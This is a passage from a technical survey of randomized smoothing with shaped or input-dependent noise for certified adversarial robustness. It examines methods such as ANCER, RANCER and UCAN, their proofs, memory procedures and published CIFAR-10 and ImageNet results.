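In many applications the inputs are measurements with different units and meanings, and an attacker cannot change them all equally. A loan applicant's age and number of dependants are correlated, for instance, and malware has to keep the permissions it needs to do its job. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, therefore describe the threat as all δ with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω determines the shape. They derive Ω in several ways:

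- from the covariance of the training data, either all of it or only the class the attacker wants to imitate;
- from each feature's importance, measured by its correlation with the label or by its Shapley value, an estimate of its contribution to the prediction;
- from an expert's list of the features that an attacker can change.

Most of their experiments use these shapes in adversarial training, which gives no certificate. On PDF malware, training with perturbations shaped by the covariance of harmless files stopped 92.9% of the altered files produced by the attack program EvadeML. Training with equal perturbations in all directions stopped 87.4%, and ordinary training stopped 11.1%. On Windows malware, the covariance of harmless files did nearly as well as an expert's list at all but one perturbation size.

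Erdemir and colleagues also used noise of these shapes to smooth a detector of Twitter spammers. The table shows the share of samples they certified, with the average perturbation length held at 2.8.

| Perturbations in training | Isotropic noise | Correlation with label | Shapley values | Covariance, all accounts | Covariance, legitimate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 51% | 61% | 64% | 66% | 66% |
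| Covariance of legitimate accounts | 62% | 67% | 71% | 85% | 90% |

Each column covers a different set of perturbations, so 90% is better than 62% only if real attackers stay within the shape certified in the 90% column. Comparing the two rows within a column is safer because the certified shape is the same. Training with the covariance shape helped in every column, including the one for isotropic noise.

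ANCER puts the most noise on pixels that hardly affect the prediction, and the importance-based shapes reverse this pattern. Erdemir and colleagues base their shape on the threat, which ANCER does not. They allow the largest changes to the most important features because an attacker gains most from changing those.

If an attacker cannot change a feature, adding noise to it can only reduce accuracy. Without that noise, the certified ellipsoid has zero width in that feature's direction and therefore zero volume, but it can still contain every change the attacker can make. Erdemir and colleagues use masks that keep noise off such features in training, but not in their smoothing tests.

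Their smoothing theorem is weaker than it needs to be. It replaces Φ⁻¹(p_A) with the difference between two quantiles of the χ distribution, which describes the length of a standard normal vector. For the 31 features of the spam data and p_A = 0.9, the theorem certifies a Mahalanobis length of 0.93 instead of 1.28. The certificates are still valid, because the χ formula never gives a larger length than the ellipsoid theorem.

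### Noise on the parameters of a transformation

A rotation or a shift changes most pixels, so the L2 norm of the change is usually far larger than any certified radius. But the transformation has only one or two parameters. *TSS* gives both facts as reasons for adding noise to the parameters instead of the pixels.

Each parameter can have its own noise scale. Suppose a camera shakes mostly from side to side, and the noise shifts the image randomly with standard deviation 10 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically. If r = 1.28, the certified region is an ellipse that extends 12.8 pixels to either side and 3.8 up or down. The noise can also be correlated without the storage problems of a full matrix over pixels, because the covariance matrix for two parameters has only four entries. The fixed shape can therefore match the expected movement closely.

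For rotations, the main difficulty is the error from interpolating between pixels. Fischer and colleagues handle it with two layers of smoothing. They first bound the L2 norm of this error by a number E. An inner classifier, smoothed with ordinary pixel noise, gives the same answer despite any error up to E. An outer layer then adds noise to the angle and certifies a range of rotations. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, they certified half the images against rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

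The strength of the guarantee depends on how the error bound E is obtained. One method estimates E in advance from training images, so the bound holds for a new image only with a certain probability. Another calculates E for each incoming image, which an attacker may already have rotated. It computes a range for every pixel of the unknown original and sets E to the largest error possible for any original within those ranges. This gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation and makes large angles harder to certify.

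*GSmooth* (2022) argues that both of these methods handle only simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends the approach to combinations of resolvable transformations. A transformation is resolvable if applying it twice in a row is equivalent to applying it once with different parameters. *General Lipschitz* checks the certificate numerically, with little or no extra computation.

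## Whether noise chosen for one input certifies the deployed classifier

The ellipsoid theorem requires the same noise at x + δ as at x. ANCER, RANCER and UCAN's per-input generator compute the noise from the image they receive, so the theorem covers them only if the noise computed for the clean image x is also used at x + δ.

A deployed system can't keep using the noise chosen for x, because it receives x + δ from an attacker and never sees x. If it had access to x, it could classify x directly and ignore the attack. Instead, it computes new noise from x + δ, and the theorem does not relate its prediction under that noise to its prediction at x.

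ANCER and RANCER deal with this problem by remembering earlier inputs, while UCAN relies on frozen noise.

### The memory procedure

Eiras and colleagues adapted a procedure that Alfarra and colleagues had designed for balls. The system keeps a list of the inputs it has answered, each with its class and certified region. For a new input, it computes the noise, class and region as usual, then goes through all the stored entries with a different class. (Overlap between regions of the same class does no harm.)

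1. If the new input lies inside a stored region, the system abstains.
2. If the new input lies outside the stored region but the two regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer do.
3. If the regions do not overlap, the new region stays as it is.

After the last comparison, the system stores the new entry and returns its class and region.

Abstention makes the guarantee weaker than an ordinary certificate. An attacker who perturbs a stored image within its region cannot change the predicted class but may make the system abstain, and drawing more noisy copies will not prevent this. The system could return the stored class instead. Eiras and colleagues chose abstention because they would otherwise have to fit a new region inside the stored one, and finding the largest ellipsoid inside another ellipsoid is difficult. The situation never came up in their experiments.

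Checking for overlap starts with a test that takes little compute. Each ellipsoid fits inside a ball with the same centre whose radius is the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis. If the distance between two centres is greater than the sum of these radii, the ellipsoids cannot overlap. Only the remaining pairs need the exact test.

### The exact overlap test

Let the two ellipsoids have centres a and b, and semi-axes α_i and β_i along pixel i. For any t between 0 and 1, define

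K(t) = 1 − Σ_i (b_i − a_i)² / (α_i²/t + β_i²/(1 − t)).

The ellipsoids are disjoint exactly when K(t) is negative for some t.

To see why a negative K(t) rules out overlap, let q_a(z) be the squared distance of a point z from a, measured in semi-axes, so that q_a(z) ≤ 1 inside the first ellipsoid, and let q_b(z) be the same for the second. At any point inside both, the weighted average t·q_a(z) + (1 − t)·q_b(z) is at most 1. The smallest value of this average over all z is 1 − K(t). If K(t) is negative, the average is above 1 everywhere, so the ellipsoids do not overlap. K is convex, so a simple search over t finds its minimum.

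In one dimension the ellipsoids are intervals with half-widths α and β, and their centres are a distance D apart. The denominator α²/t + β²/(1 − t) is smallest at t = α/(α + β), where it equals (α + β)². So K becomes negative exactly when D > α + β, which is the condition for the intervals to be disjoint.

For example, suppose two ellipses in the plane each extend 1 horizontally and 5 vertically from their centres, which are 3 apart horizontally. The circles around them have radius 5 and overlap, so the faster test is inconclusive. The exact test gives K(½) = 1 − 9/4 = −1.25, so the ellipses are disjoint.

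If the ellipsoids overlap, Eiras and colleagues replace the new one with a ball. Its radius is either the distance from its centre to the nearest point of the stored ellipsoid or the radius of the ball inscribed in the new ellipsoid, whichever is smaller. Even a slight overlap can therefore remove most of the region. If the centres in the example are 1.9 apart instead of 3, the ellipses barely overlap, but the new region shrinks from an ellipse of area 15.7 to a circle of area 2.5.

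The printed formula for this ball contains a slip. Eiras and colleagues write the ellipsoid as (z − b)ᵀB(z − b) ≤ 1, so its semi-axes are 1/√B_ii, but they give the inscribed radius as the smallest B_ii. For semi-axes of 0.5 and 0.8, their formula gives 1.56 instead of 0.5, so the ball could extend beyond the ellipsoid. The slip should not have inflated their published results, because they obtained those results by abstaining whenever two regions overlapped.

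Rumezhak and colleagues use the general form of the same test for RANCER's tilted ellipsoids:

K(t) = 1 − (b − a)ᵀ (A⁻¹/t + B⁻¹/(1 − t))⁻¹ (b − a),

where A describes the first ellipsoid as B describes the second. With diagonal matrices, this reduces to the sum above. With tilted ellipsoids, usually no single rotation lines up both with the pixel axes, so every CIFAR-10 pair that fails the cheap test requires calculations with 3,072 × 3,072 matrices. Shrinking the new region is easier. The calculation involves only the stored ellipsoid's shape, so a program can rotate the problem into that ellipsoid's axes and solve it as ANCER does.

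### When the perturbed image arrives first

The protection depends on the order in which the system receives the inputs. Suppose the clean input is x = 0 and the attacker's version is 0.8. If the system computes the noise afresh for each input, it predicts class A at 0 with a certified half-width of 1, and class B at 0.8 with a certified half-width of 0.5.

If the clean input arrives first, the system stores the interval from −1 to 1 and then abstains on the perturbed input at 0.8. If the perturbed input arrives first, the memory is empty, so the system returns class B and stores the interval from 0.3 to 1.3. When the clean input then arrives, the system returns class A but shrinks the half-width of that input's interval from 1 to 0.3.

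The attack succeeds without violating any certificate, since the half-width of 0.3 does not cover 0.8. But anyone who tested the system only on clean images would have recorded a certified radius of 1 for this input and expected it to withstand the attack. An attacker may send only the perturbed image, and the memory offers no protection if the system has never processed the clean one.

The memory guarantee does not depend on smoothing. An undefended network could assign a ball of radius 10 to every input it answers and run the same procedure. The system would then abstain rather than give a later input inside a stored ball a different class. The memory alone therefore provides the guarantee for images the system has already answered. Only the smoothing theorem could provide one for new images, and it doesn't apply when the noise changes from input to input.

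Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that the order of inputs matters, but they found the effect almost negligible because few certified regions overlapped. Their evidence comes from clean test images, which are usually far apart, whereas an attacker picks an image close to the target.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* raises the same concern about an earlier memory-based method for certified balls, and notes that an attacker could exploit the order of the inputs. Its example is a face-recognition camera at a high-security building, which would have to keep the same memory for its entire working life because a restart would erase the protection. Eiras and colleagues, by contrast, recommend clearing the memory whenever the model is updated, which limits the overhead but removes every earlier guarantee.

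The computation needed for each prediction grows in proportion to the number of stored inputs. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes up to 50 million comparisons, and a system that has answered a million inputs may need a million comparisons for the next one. Eiras and colleagues suggest reducing this computation with k-d trees, a data structure for finding nearby points. Sun and colleagues add that such a system cannot process inputs in parallel, because each answer depends on the earlier ones.

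### UCAN's argument for frozen noise

Hong and colleagues present their guarantee as Theorem 7. It covers noise whose offsets μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x) are functions of x alone. If the top class wins with probabilities p_A and p_B, the theorem concludes that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with

‖δ/σ(x)‖ ≤ R(p_A, p_B),

where R is the radius for isotropic noise.

The UCAN paper defends keeping the noise fixed for each clean input by arguing that a certificate concerns only that input, so the method doesn't need to add noise to perturbed inputs. It contrasts this with ANCER and RANCER, whose noise it describes as depending on both the input x and the perturbation δ.

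The contrast does not hold for the methods as deployed. ANCER and RANCER also compute the noise from a single image, and the noise depends on δ only because that image may be x + δ. The same is true of UCAN, since its published prediction algorithm starts by generating noise parameters for the input it receives. The only difference from ANCER in this respect is that UCAN has no memory.

The proof also contains a mistake that is easy to fix. It defines the map h_x(z) = σ(x)·z + μ(x) and applies it to x plus isotropic noise. This multiplies the image itself by σ(x), as well as the noise. For a pixel with brightness 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.5 and no offset, the classifier receives copies centred on 0.8, but the map centres them on 0.4. Hong and colleagues' proof of their general theorem avoids this by adding x − σ(x)·x to the offset, and the same term repairs Theorem 7. (A later line also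 multiplies δ by σ(x) where it should leave δ unchanged.)

The repaired proof is correct for frozen noise, but in it g(x + δ) still uses μ(x) and σ(x), while the deployed classifier uses μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ). The theorem therefore certifies a separate classifier for each image. UCAN's certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set describes 10,000 classifiers, each evaluated at a single image, and none of them is the system a user would query.

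### A fragile classifier with a radius of 3.8

An extreme example shows how much the two can differ. Let c be an undefended network that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but changes its answer under tiny perturbations. Each of the ten classes has a prototype, an image in which every pixel's brightness is randomly set to 0.1 or 0.9. The base classifier f assigns each noisy copy to the class of the nearest prototype.

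For an input x, the generator sets every standard deviation to 1 and picks the offset that turns x into the prototype of class c(x). The noisy copies are then

x + μ(x) + z = prototype of c(x) + z.

Two prototypes are about 31 apart, so noise with standard deviation 1 would have to move a copy nearly 16 standard deviations toward another prototype to change its class. All 100,000 copies therefore get the same class, and the certified radius is about 3.8, the largest that this many samples can certify. Theorem 7's conditions hold because the noise depends only on x. The reported certified accuracy would be 95% at every radius up to 3.8.

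The deployed system is no more robust than c. Given x + δ, it moves the image to the prototype of c(x + δ), so its output changes whenever c's does. If the noise were frozen, the copies would stay close to the original prototype, as the theorem requires.

The offsets in this example are at most 0.9, within UCAN's limit of 1. UCAN's loss would also favour this arrangement, since it doesn't penalise large offsets. The small generator probably doesn't produce such an extreme case, but it tends to pair strong noise with large offsets, so UCAN's high certified accuracies are weak evidence that the deployed classifier is robust.

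Better evidence could come from an attack that searches each certified region for a perturbation that changes the prediction, with the noise recomputed at every step. Finding one would show that the certificate does not cover the deployed classifier, but failing to find one would not prove that it does. Hong and colleagues' main experiments do not include such an attack.

Removing the offsets would not solve the problem, because the noise shape can also reveal the class. Suppose there are two classes, and the generator adds strong noise to the left half of the image when c picks the first and to the right half when c picks the second. A base classifier could then predict the class from which half is noisier, without using the image content. Each half of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,536 values, enough to make this comparison almost always correct. ANCER is less exposed to this failure than UCAN,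 because its search does not train the base classifier.

### How much the noise can change between nearby inputs

Even a small change in the noise can matter in high dimensions. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calculates the limit on such changes for isotropic noise. For N coordinates, the squared length of the noise vector averages Nσ², and its standard deviation is √(2/N) times that average, or 2.6% for CIFAR-10. Reducing σ by 5% reduces the squared length by about 10%, which is nearly four standard deviations. A base classifier could therefore tell the two noise levels apart from the length alone.

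The next table gives the smallest ratio σ(x + δ)/σ(x) at which certification is possible when σ is smaller at the perturbed input. Below that ratio, the vote counts at x cannot certify x + δ, no matter how small δ is.

| p_A at the clean input | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

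These limits are too loose for real perturbations, because part of the gap also has to cover the shift δ. The two values of σ must be even closer to certify a useful distance.

A similar limit applies to the noise shape. If each σ_i changes by a small fraction ε_i, the best statistical test separates the old and new noise by about

√(2(ε_1² + … + ε_N²))

standard deviations. Certification from vote counts becomes impossible once this exceeds roughly Φ⁻¹(p_A). For CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.999, a change of about 4% in every pixel value is enough, even if half of them go up and half go down. So is a 20% change in 5% of them. A noise map that follows an object's outline could easily change by more than that when an attacker alters the image.

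One sound approach lets the noise change very slowly. The paper proves a certificate for any σ(x) whose logarithm changes by at most a fixed amount k per unit of distance. At each distance from x, the certificate uses the worst σ that this rule allows. In the experiments, k was 0.01 or 0.02, so σ could change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. The method set σ from the average distance to the 20 nearest training images. Its certified accuracy was higher than with fixed noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, but generally lower at 0.5. Numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet.

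### Choosing noise that stays constant near each input

Sun and colleagues let σ differ greatly between distant images but keep it constant around each one, so that the ordinary theorem applies there. They smooth the network that chooses σ, using a separate, fixed noise level, to get a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change. A second certificate gives a radius R_c for the class, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. Each certificate is allowed half of the total failure probability of 0.001.

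The method avoids the limits in the table, and so has more freedom in choosing σ, because σ does not change inside the certified region. The paper attributes this freedom to a proof based on smoothness instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the type of proof is not the reason. The limits come from an actual worst-case classifier, so they apply to any proof that uses only vote counts.

The table compares Sun and colleagues' method with fixed noise on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 draws. They fine-tuned the classifier for their own method but not for the other rows.

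| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| σ chosen for each input | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 3.1% |

Choosing σ for each input gives useful results over the whole range of radii, which none of the fixed values does. But fixed noise with σ = 0.5 is slightly better at every listed radius up to 1.25, even without fine-tuning. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for fixed noise, and the time does not grow with the number of earlier inputs.

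Sun and colleagues choose only the strength of the noise, but their argument also works for its shape. A smoothed network could choose from a short list of covariance matrices, for example one for each likely position of the object. The certified region would then be the part of the ellipsoid within R_σ of the input. If the ellipse has semi-axes of 0.81 and 1.62 and R_σ is 1.2, the longer axis is cut off at 1.2 because the choice of shape is certified only up to that distance. Elongated ellipsoids would lose the most volume. The network that chooses the shape could use fixed anisotropic noise to reduce the loss, but a single noise shape would suit some ellipsoids better than others.

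Another sound design looks at the image twice. The first look adds fixed noise, and the second adds noise whose shape depends only on the noisy result of the first. Once the first noisy image is given, the second noise is the same whether the input was x or x + δ. The classifier's answer is safe if

√(m_1² + m_2²) < r,

where m_1 is the Mahalanobis length of δ under the first noise, and m_2 is the greatest length it can have under any shape the second look might use.

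Sun and colleagues describe *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, by Lyu and colleagues (2024), as a two-stage method of this general kind that splits a fixed noise budget and works for L∞ perturbations but not L2. The difference comes from m_2. An L∞ attacker can change every pixel by at most ε, so m_2 is at most ε times the square root of 1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_N². The second look can reduce the noise on important pixels and increase it elsewhere while keeping that sum fixed. But an L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into the pixel with the least noise, so m_2 depends on the smallest σ_i that any of the shapes allows.

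## Whether shaped noise also enlarges the certified ball

An attacker who can add any perturbation of L2 norm up to ε will look for the direction in which the classifier is weakest. A guarantee against this attacker has to cover the whole ball of radius ε, so a certified ellipsoid provides one only up to the radius of its inscribed ball. Suppose one method certifies a circle of radius 1 and another certifies an ellipse with semi-axes 0.5 and 50. The ellipse has 25 times the area, but it does not cover perturbations barely longer than 0.5 along its short axis.

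On this worst-case view, shaped noise is worth the extra work only if the inscribed ball is larger than the best ball from isotropic noise. Per-input methods such as ANCER need a larger gain to be worthwhile, since every prediction requires a search and a check against memory.

Supporters of ellipsoids accept the geometry. Eiras and colleagues agree that L2 certificates are useful for reasoning about worst-case performance. Hong and colleagues call the L2 radius a "conservative, worst-direction certificate" and treat volume as an additional metric, not a formal guarantee. However, the worst-case view assumes that L2 length measures how hard a change is for the attacker to make. If some features are easier to change than others, as in malware, the ball has the wrong shape for the threat too.

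### ANCER's L2 results

ANCER mainly maximizes volume, but its inscribed balls were also larger than the isotropic ones in most of the experiments. The table shows certified accuracy by L2 radius on CIFAR-10 for two training methods.

| Training | Noise | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Same σ for every input | 86% | 71% | 51% | 27% | 14% | 6% | 2% | 0.722 |
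| Cohen and colleagues | Best σ for each input | 82% | 76% | 62% | 39% | 24% | 14% | 8% | 1.117 |
| Cohen and colleagues | ANCER | 86% | 85% | 77% | 53% | 31% | 17% | 10% | 1.449 |
| MACER | Same σ for every input | 87% | 76% | 59% | 37% | 24% | 14% | 9% | 0.970 |
| MACER | Best σ for each input | 88% | 80% | 66% | 40% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 1.007 |
| MACER | ANCER | 84% | 80% | 67% | 34% | 15% | 11% | 9% | 1.136 |

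The ImageNet results are for networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method.

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same σ for every input | 70% | 56% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 14% | 12% | 1.098 |
| Best σ for each input | 71% | 59% | 46% | 36% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 1.234 |
| ANCER | 70% | 70% | 62% | 61% | 42% | 36% | 29% | 1.810 |

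The second row of each group separates the effect of the noise's shape from that of its strength. With Cohen and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10, a little over half of the rise in average radius came from choosing the strength for each image, and the rest from the shape. On ImageNet, the shape accounted for about four fifths of the rise.

Shaped noise helped less when networks had more elaborate training. On CIFAR-10, ANCER's average radius was larger than that of the best isotropic σ by 30% with Cohen and colleagues' training, 21% with adversarial training and 13% with MACER. On ImageNet, the gain was 47% with Cohen and colleagues' training and 27% with adversarial training.

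With MACER, ANCER was one percentage point ahead of the best isotropic σ at radius 0.5 but six points behind at radius 1.0. Using the same σ for every input beat both per-input methods at radii 1.5 and 2.0. ANCER never lets a σ_i fall below the isotropic σ it starts from, so when its ball was smaller than the isotropic one, the gap must have fallen because the extra noise made the network less confident.

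ANCER's higher average certified radius for MACER may also come from a small share of the images. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Between radii 0 and 2.5, that area is about 0.88 for ANCER and 0.90 for the best isotropic σ. If the printed average describes the same curve, the whole gain comes from radii above 2.5, which only about 9% of the images reach.

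### The extra noise as part of the base classifier

It is surprising that the ball grows at all, because its radius is r·σ_min and adding noise to the other pixels usually lowers r. Hong and Hong state that larger noise on those pixels does not affect the certified radius, but this is true only if the vote stays the same.

The covariance matrix can be split into two parts,

Σ = σ_min² I + (Σ − σ_min² I),

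where I is the identity matrix. The first part describes isotropic noise at the lowest level found in any direction. The second has no negative eigenvalues, so it is a valid covariance matrix too. Since the covariances of independent Gaussian vectors add up, a draw from N(0, Σ) has the same distribution as u + v, where u is the isotropic noise and v is the extra noise.

We can treat v as part of the base classifier by defining a new classifier that adds a random v to its input and passes the result to f. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows a base classifier to be random, so it applies to this one with isotropic noise u. The votes are the same as before, so the theorem gives the radius σ_min·r, which is the radius of the inscribed ball.

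In the two-pixel example, the variances along the two diagonals are 1.6 and 0.4, so the isotropic part has variance 0.4 in each pixel. The rest of the noise is a random brightness shift, shared by both pixels, with variance 0.6. The inscribed circle is therefore the ordinary certificate for a network that randomly brightens or darkens each picture before classifying it.

At a given σ_min, the ball grows only if averaging over the extra noise raises the network's confidence at the clean input. Suppose σ_min is 0.25 and 95% of the noisy copies get the right class with isotropic noise alone, which gives a radius of 0.41. The radius rises to 0.58 if the extra noise raises that share to 99%, and falls to 0.32 if it lowers the share to 90%.

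This also means that a larger ball comes from an improvement in the base classifier, which other methods could also achieve. Better training is the obvious alternative, and it may explain why ANCER gained least on the MACER networks.

### When extra noise helps

A linear classifier never benefits. For the flat boundary wᵀδ = b, the gap is b/√(wᵀΣw). Since wᵀΣw is at least σ_min²‖w‖²,

r·σ_min ≤ b/‖w‖.

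The right-hand side is the distance to the boundary, which isotropic noise already certifies at any σ. The two sides are equal only if the extra noise never moves a copy toward or away from the boundary. For example, if the boundary is the line δ_1 + δ_2 = √2, its distance is 1. With standard deviations of 1 and 3 on the two pixels, the gap is √2/√10 = 0.45, so the inscribed circle has less than half the radius of the isotropic circle.

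Extra noise can't help either if the region of class A is convex and symmetric about the input, like the strip between two parallel lines with the input halfway between them. Anderson's theorem implies that more Gaussian noise can't raise the chance of staying inside such a region.

A less regular region can reverse the result. Suppose f gives class B wherever |δ_1| > 3 and in a narrow corridor where δ_1 > 0.5 and |δ_2| < 0.5, and gives class A everywhere else. The best isotropic noise has σ of about 1.8, which gives class A 83% of the vote and a radius of 1.71. Raising σ to 9 along the second axis while keeping it at 1.8 along the first increases class A's share of the vote to 89% and the radius of the inscribed circle to 2.20. The extra noise moves most copies sideways out of the corridor without pushing any past the lines at δ_1 = ±3.

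### Why the ball grew in ANCER's experiments

Eiras and colleagues considered two explanations for their larger balls. The optimized shape might increase the gap, or the isotropic search might have stopped too early, so that ANCER's additional steps simply found a higher noise level for every pixel.

To test whether the gain came from larger σ values or larger gaps, Eiras and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially at σ = 0.25 and gave the isotropic search another 100 steps, so that both methods had the same total. The isotropic σ and ANCER's smallest σ_i then had similar distributions over the test images, but ANCER's gaps were much larger. The gain therefore came mainly from the gap, because averaging over the extra noise made the network more confident. Eiras and colleagues conclude that ANCER's noise is better aligned with the decision boundaries.

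Alignment alone does not explain why the vote rises, because noise that completely avoids a boundary leaves the vote unchanged, as in the linear case. Another factor must make the network more confident than it is with isotropic noise alone, and there are at least three possibilities.

The network works best at the noise level it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.25 is trained mostly on noisy copies at a distance of about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 14 from the clean image. If the best isotropic σ for an image is lower than 0.25, extra noise on unimportant pixels brings the copies' distance from the clean image closer to 14.

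Another possibility is that the network has small misclassified regions like the corridor, and the extra noise averages them out. Adversarial training and MACER train the network to keep the same prediction near each image, so they should leave fewer such regions. This fits the smaller gains on those networks.

The most worrying possibility is that the search finds noise patterns that push the network toward whichever class is already ahead. ANCER adjusts 3,072 noise levels on a CIFAR-10 image, or 150,528 on ImageNet, to maximize the leading class's advantage. If the network reacts to the pattern of the noise itself, the search would exploit that reaction. The ImageNet results are compatible with this. ANCER's certified accuracy was 70% at both radius 0 and radius 0.5, so almost every image that the best network at radius 0.5 classified correctly also had a certified radius of at least 0.5.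 With a fixed σ, certified accuracy fell from 70% to 56% over the same range.

To test whether the noise pattern itself steers the network, one could apply the pattern found for one image to images of other classes and check whether their predictions shift toward the first image's class. Eiras and colleagues do not report such a test. Steering would matter because a deployed system computes a new pattern for the attacker's image, and that pattern could favour a different class.

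### Uniform noise leaves less room for growth

The certified ball hardly grew when Eiras and colleagues used uniform noise and measured perturbations in the L1 norm. ANCER raised the average L1 radius from 0.946 to 0.980 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.729 to 0.730 on ImageNet. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 58% to 63% on CIFAR-10 and from 46% to 48% on ImageNet. The ImageNet proxy radius more than doubled in the same experiment, so nearly all the added volume lay outside the inscribed ball.

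The formula for the gap may explain this. For uniform noise, the gap is p_A − p_B, which cannot exceed 1. If the top class's share of the vote rises from 95% to 99.9% and the runner-up gets the rest, this gap grows by only 11%, from 0.90 to 0.998. The same change nearly doubles the gap for Gaussian noise, from 1.64 to 3.09. Higher confidence therefore enlarges a Gaussian ball much more than a uniform one.

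### Why published figures for ANCER differ

Published figures for ANCER's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 0.5 range from 41% to 77%. The table lists the network behind each figure. All are ResNet-18s, which Eiras and colleagues used instead of the larger ResNet-110 to save computing time.

| Reported by | Training | σ in training | Same σ for every input | Best σ for each input | ANCER |
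|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Four levels combined | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| Eiras and colleagues | Adversarial | Four levels combined | 55% | 63% | 73% |
| Eiras and colleagues | MACER | Four levels combined | 59% | 66% | 67% |
| Eiras and colleagues | Adversarial | 1.0 | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| Rumezhak and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated, probably 0.12 | 1% | 15% | 43% |
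| Hong and colleagues | MACER, copied from Eiras and colleagues | Four levels combined | – | – | 67% |

The combined rows draw on networks trained at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and no single network can match them at every radius. For example, no fixed σ gives both the 86% at radius 0 and the 2% at radius 2.5 listed for Cohen and colleagues' method.

ANCER also enlarged the ball on a single network. With adversarial training at σ = 1, its average radius was about 25% larger than that of the best isotropic σ. The gain therefore does not depend on combining networks, although combining them raises the absolute figures.

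Rumezhak and colleagues took their weights from the ANCER repository and did not state the training noise. Their results with a fixed σ suggest it was 0.12, the lowest of the four levels that Eiras and colleagues used, because certified accuracy dropped to 1% at radius 0.5, while σ = 0.25 would allow radii of up to about 0.95. The match is not exact, since σ = 0.12 with 100,000 draws allows no radius above 0.46, and certified accuracy at 0.5 should therefore be zero. Either the noise at certification was slightly stronger or the number of draws was larger.

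The 43% is therefore low because the network is unsuited to large radii, and it does not contradict the 77%. The increase over fixed noise was larger on this network, at 42 percentage points compared with 26.

This network also helps narrow down why the ball grows. ANCER certified 22% of the images at radius 0.75, which requires a σ_min of at least 0.20 with 100,000 draws. If the training noise was 0.12, every pixel of those images had more noise than was used in training. Any extra noise moved the copies further from the training level, so a better match to that level cannot explain the larger gaps for those images.

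The 67% in the UCAN paper is again the MACER figure. For ImageNet, Hong and colleagues instead copied the row for adversarial training, which has 66% at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues' training has 70%. Their discussion also gives ANCER 31% at radius 1.25 on CIFAR-10, but their table has no ANCER figure at that radius, and 31% is the result for Cohen and colleagues' training at radius 1.5. The correct figure at 1.25 must be between 31% and 53%, so UCAN's 75% would still be higher, but by less than Hong and colleagues suggest.

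The architecture also differs, since UCAN's CIFAR-10 classifier is a ResNet-110. Even with a fixed σ and the same training method, Hong and colleagues list 43% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while Eiras and colleagues list 51%. The network and its training details can produce a gap this large without any change in the noise shape.

Comparing methods on different networks can reverse their ranking. In Hong and colleagues' table, ANCER leads RANCER by 67% to 48% at radius 0.5 because the RANCER figure comes from the low-noise network. When Rumezhak and colleagues ran both methods on that network, RANCER led by 48% to 43%.

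## What certified volume measures in thousands of dimensions

Like ANCER and one version of UCAN, the method of Rumezhak and colleagues aims for a large certified volume. But in thousands of dimensions, an ellipsoid can have a far larger volume than a ball and still contain only shorter perturbations than the ball does in almost every direction.

### From volume to the proxy radius

The certified ellipsoid is the unit ball stretched by the matrix r·Σ^(1/2). Its volume is therefore the unit ball's volume times the determinant of that matrix, and the nth root of the determinant is the proxy radius.

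One reason to take the nth root is to avoid numerical underflow. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the unit ball has a volume of about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶, and double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero. ANCER's code avoids this by taking the nth root of each σ_i before multiplying.

The root also makes the figures easier to interpret. A 5% larger proxy radius means about 10¹⁷ times the volume on MNIST, 10⁶⁵ times on CIFAR-10 and 10³¹⁹⁰ times on ImageNet. These ratios differ only because the images have different numbers of pixels. The median CIFAR-10 volumes that Pfrommer and colleagues give for ordinary smoothing and ANCER differ by a factor of nearly 10⁵⁰⁰, but they correspond to proxy radii of 0.51 and 0.73, respectively.

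Proxy radii are comparable only between regions of the same kind and dimension, because they leave out the volume of the unit ball. Eiras and colleagues show that a cross-polytope has volume (2r)ⁿ/n! · λ_1λ_2⋯λ_n, and they define its proxy radius the same way as an ellipsoid's. But on CIFAR-10, a cross-polytope needs a proxy radius of about 42 to match the volume of an ellipsoid with a proxy radius of 1.

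### Earlier work that maximized volume

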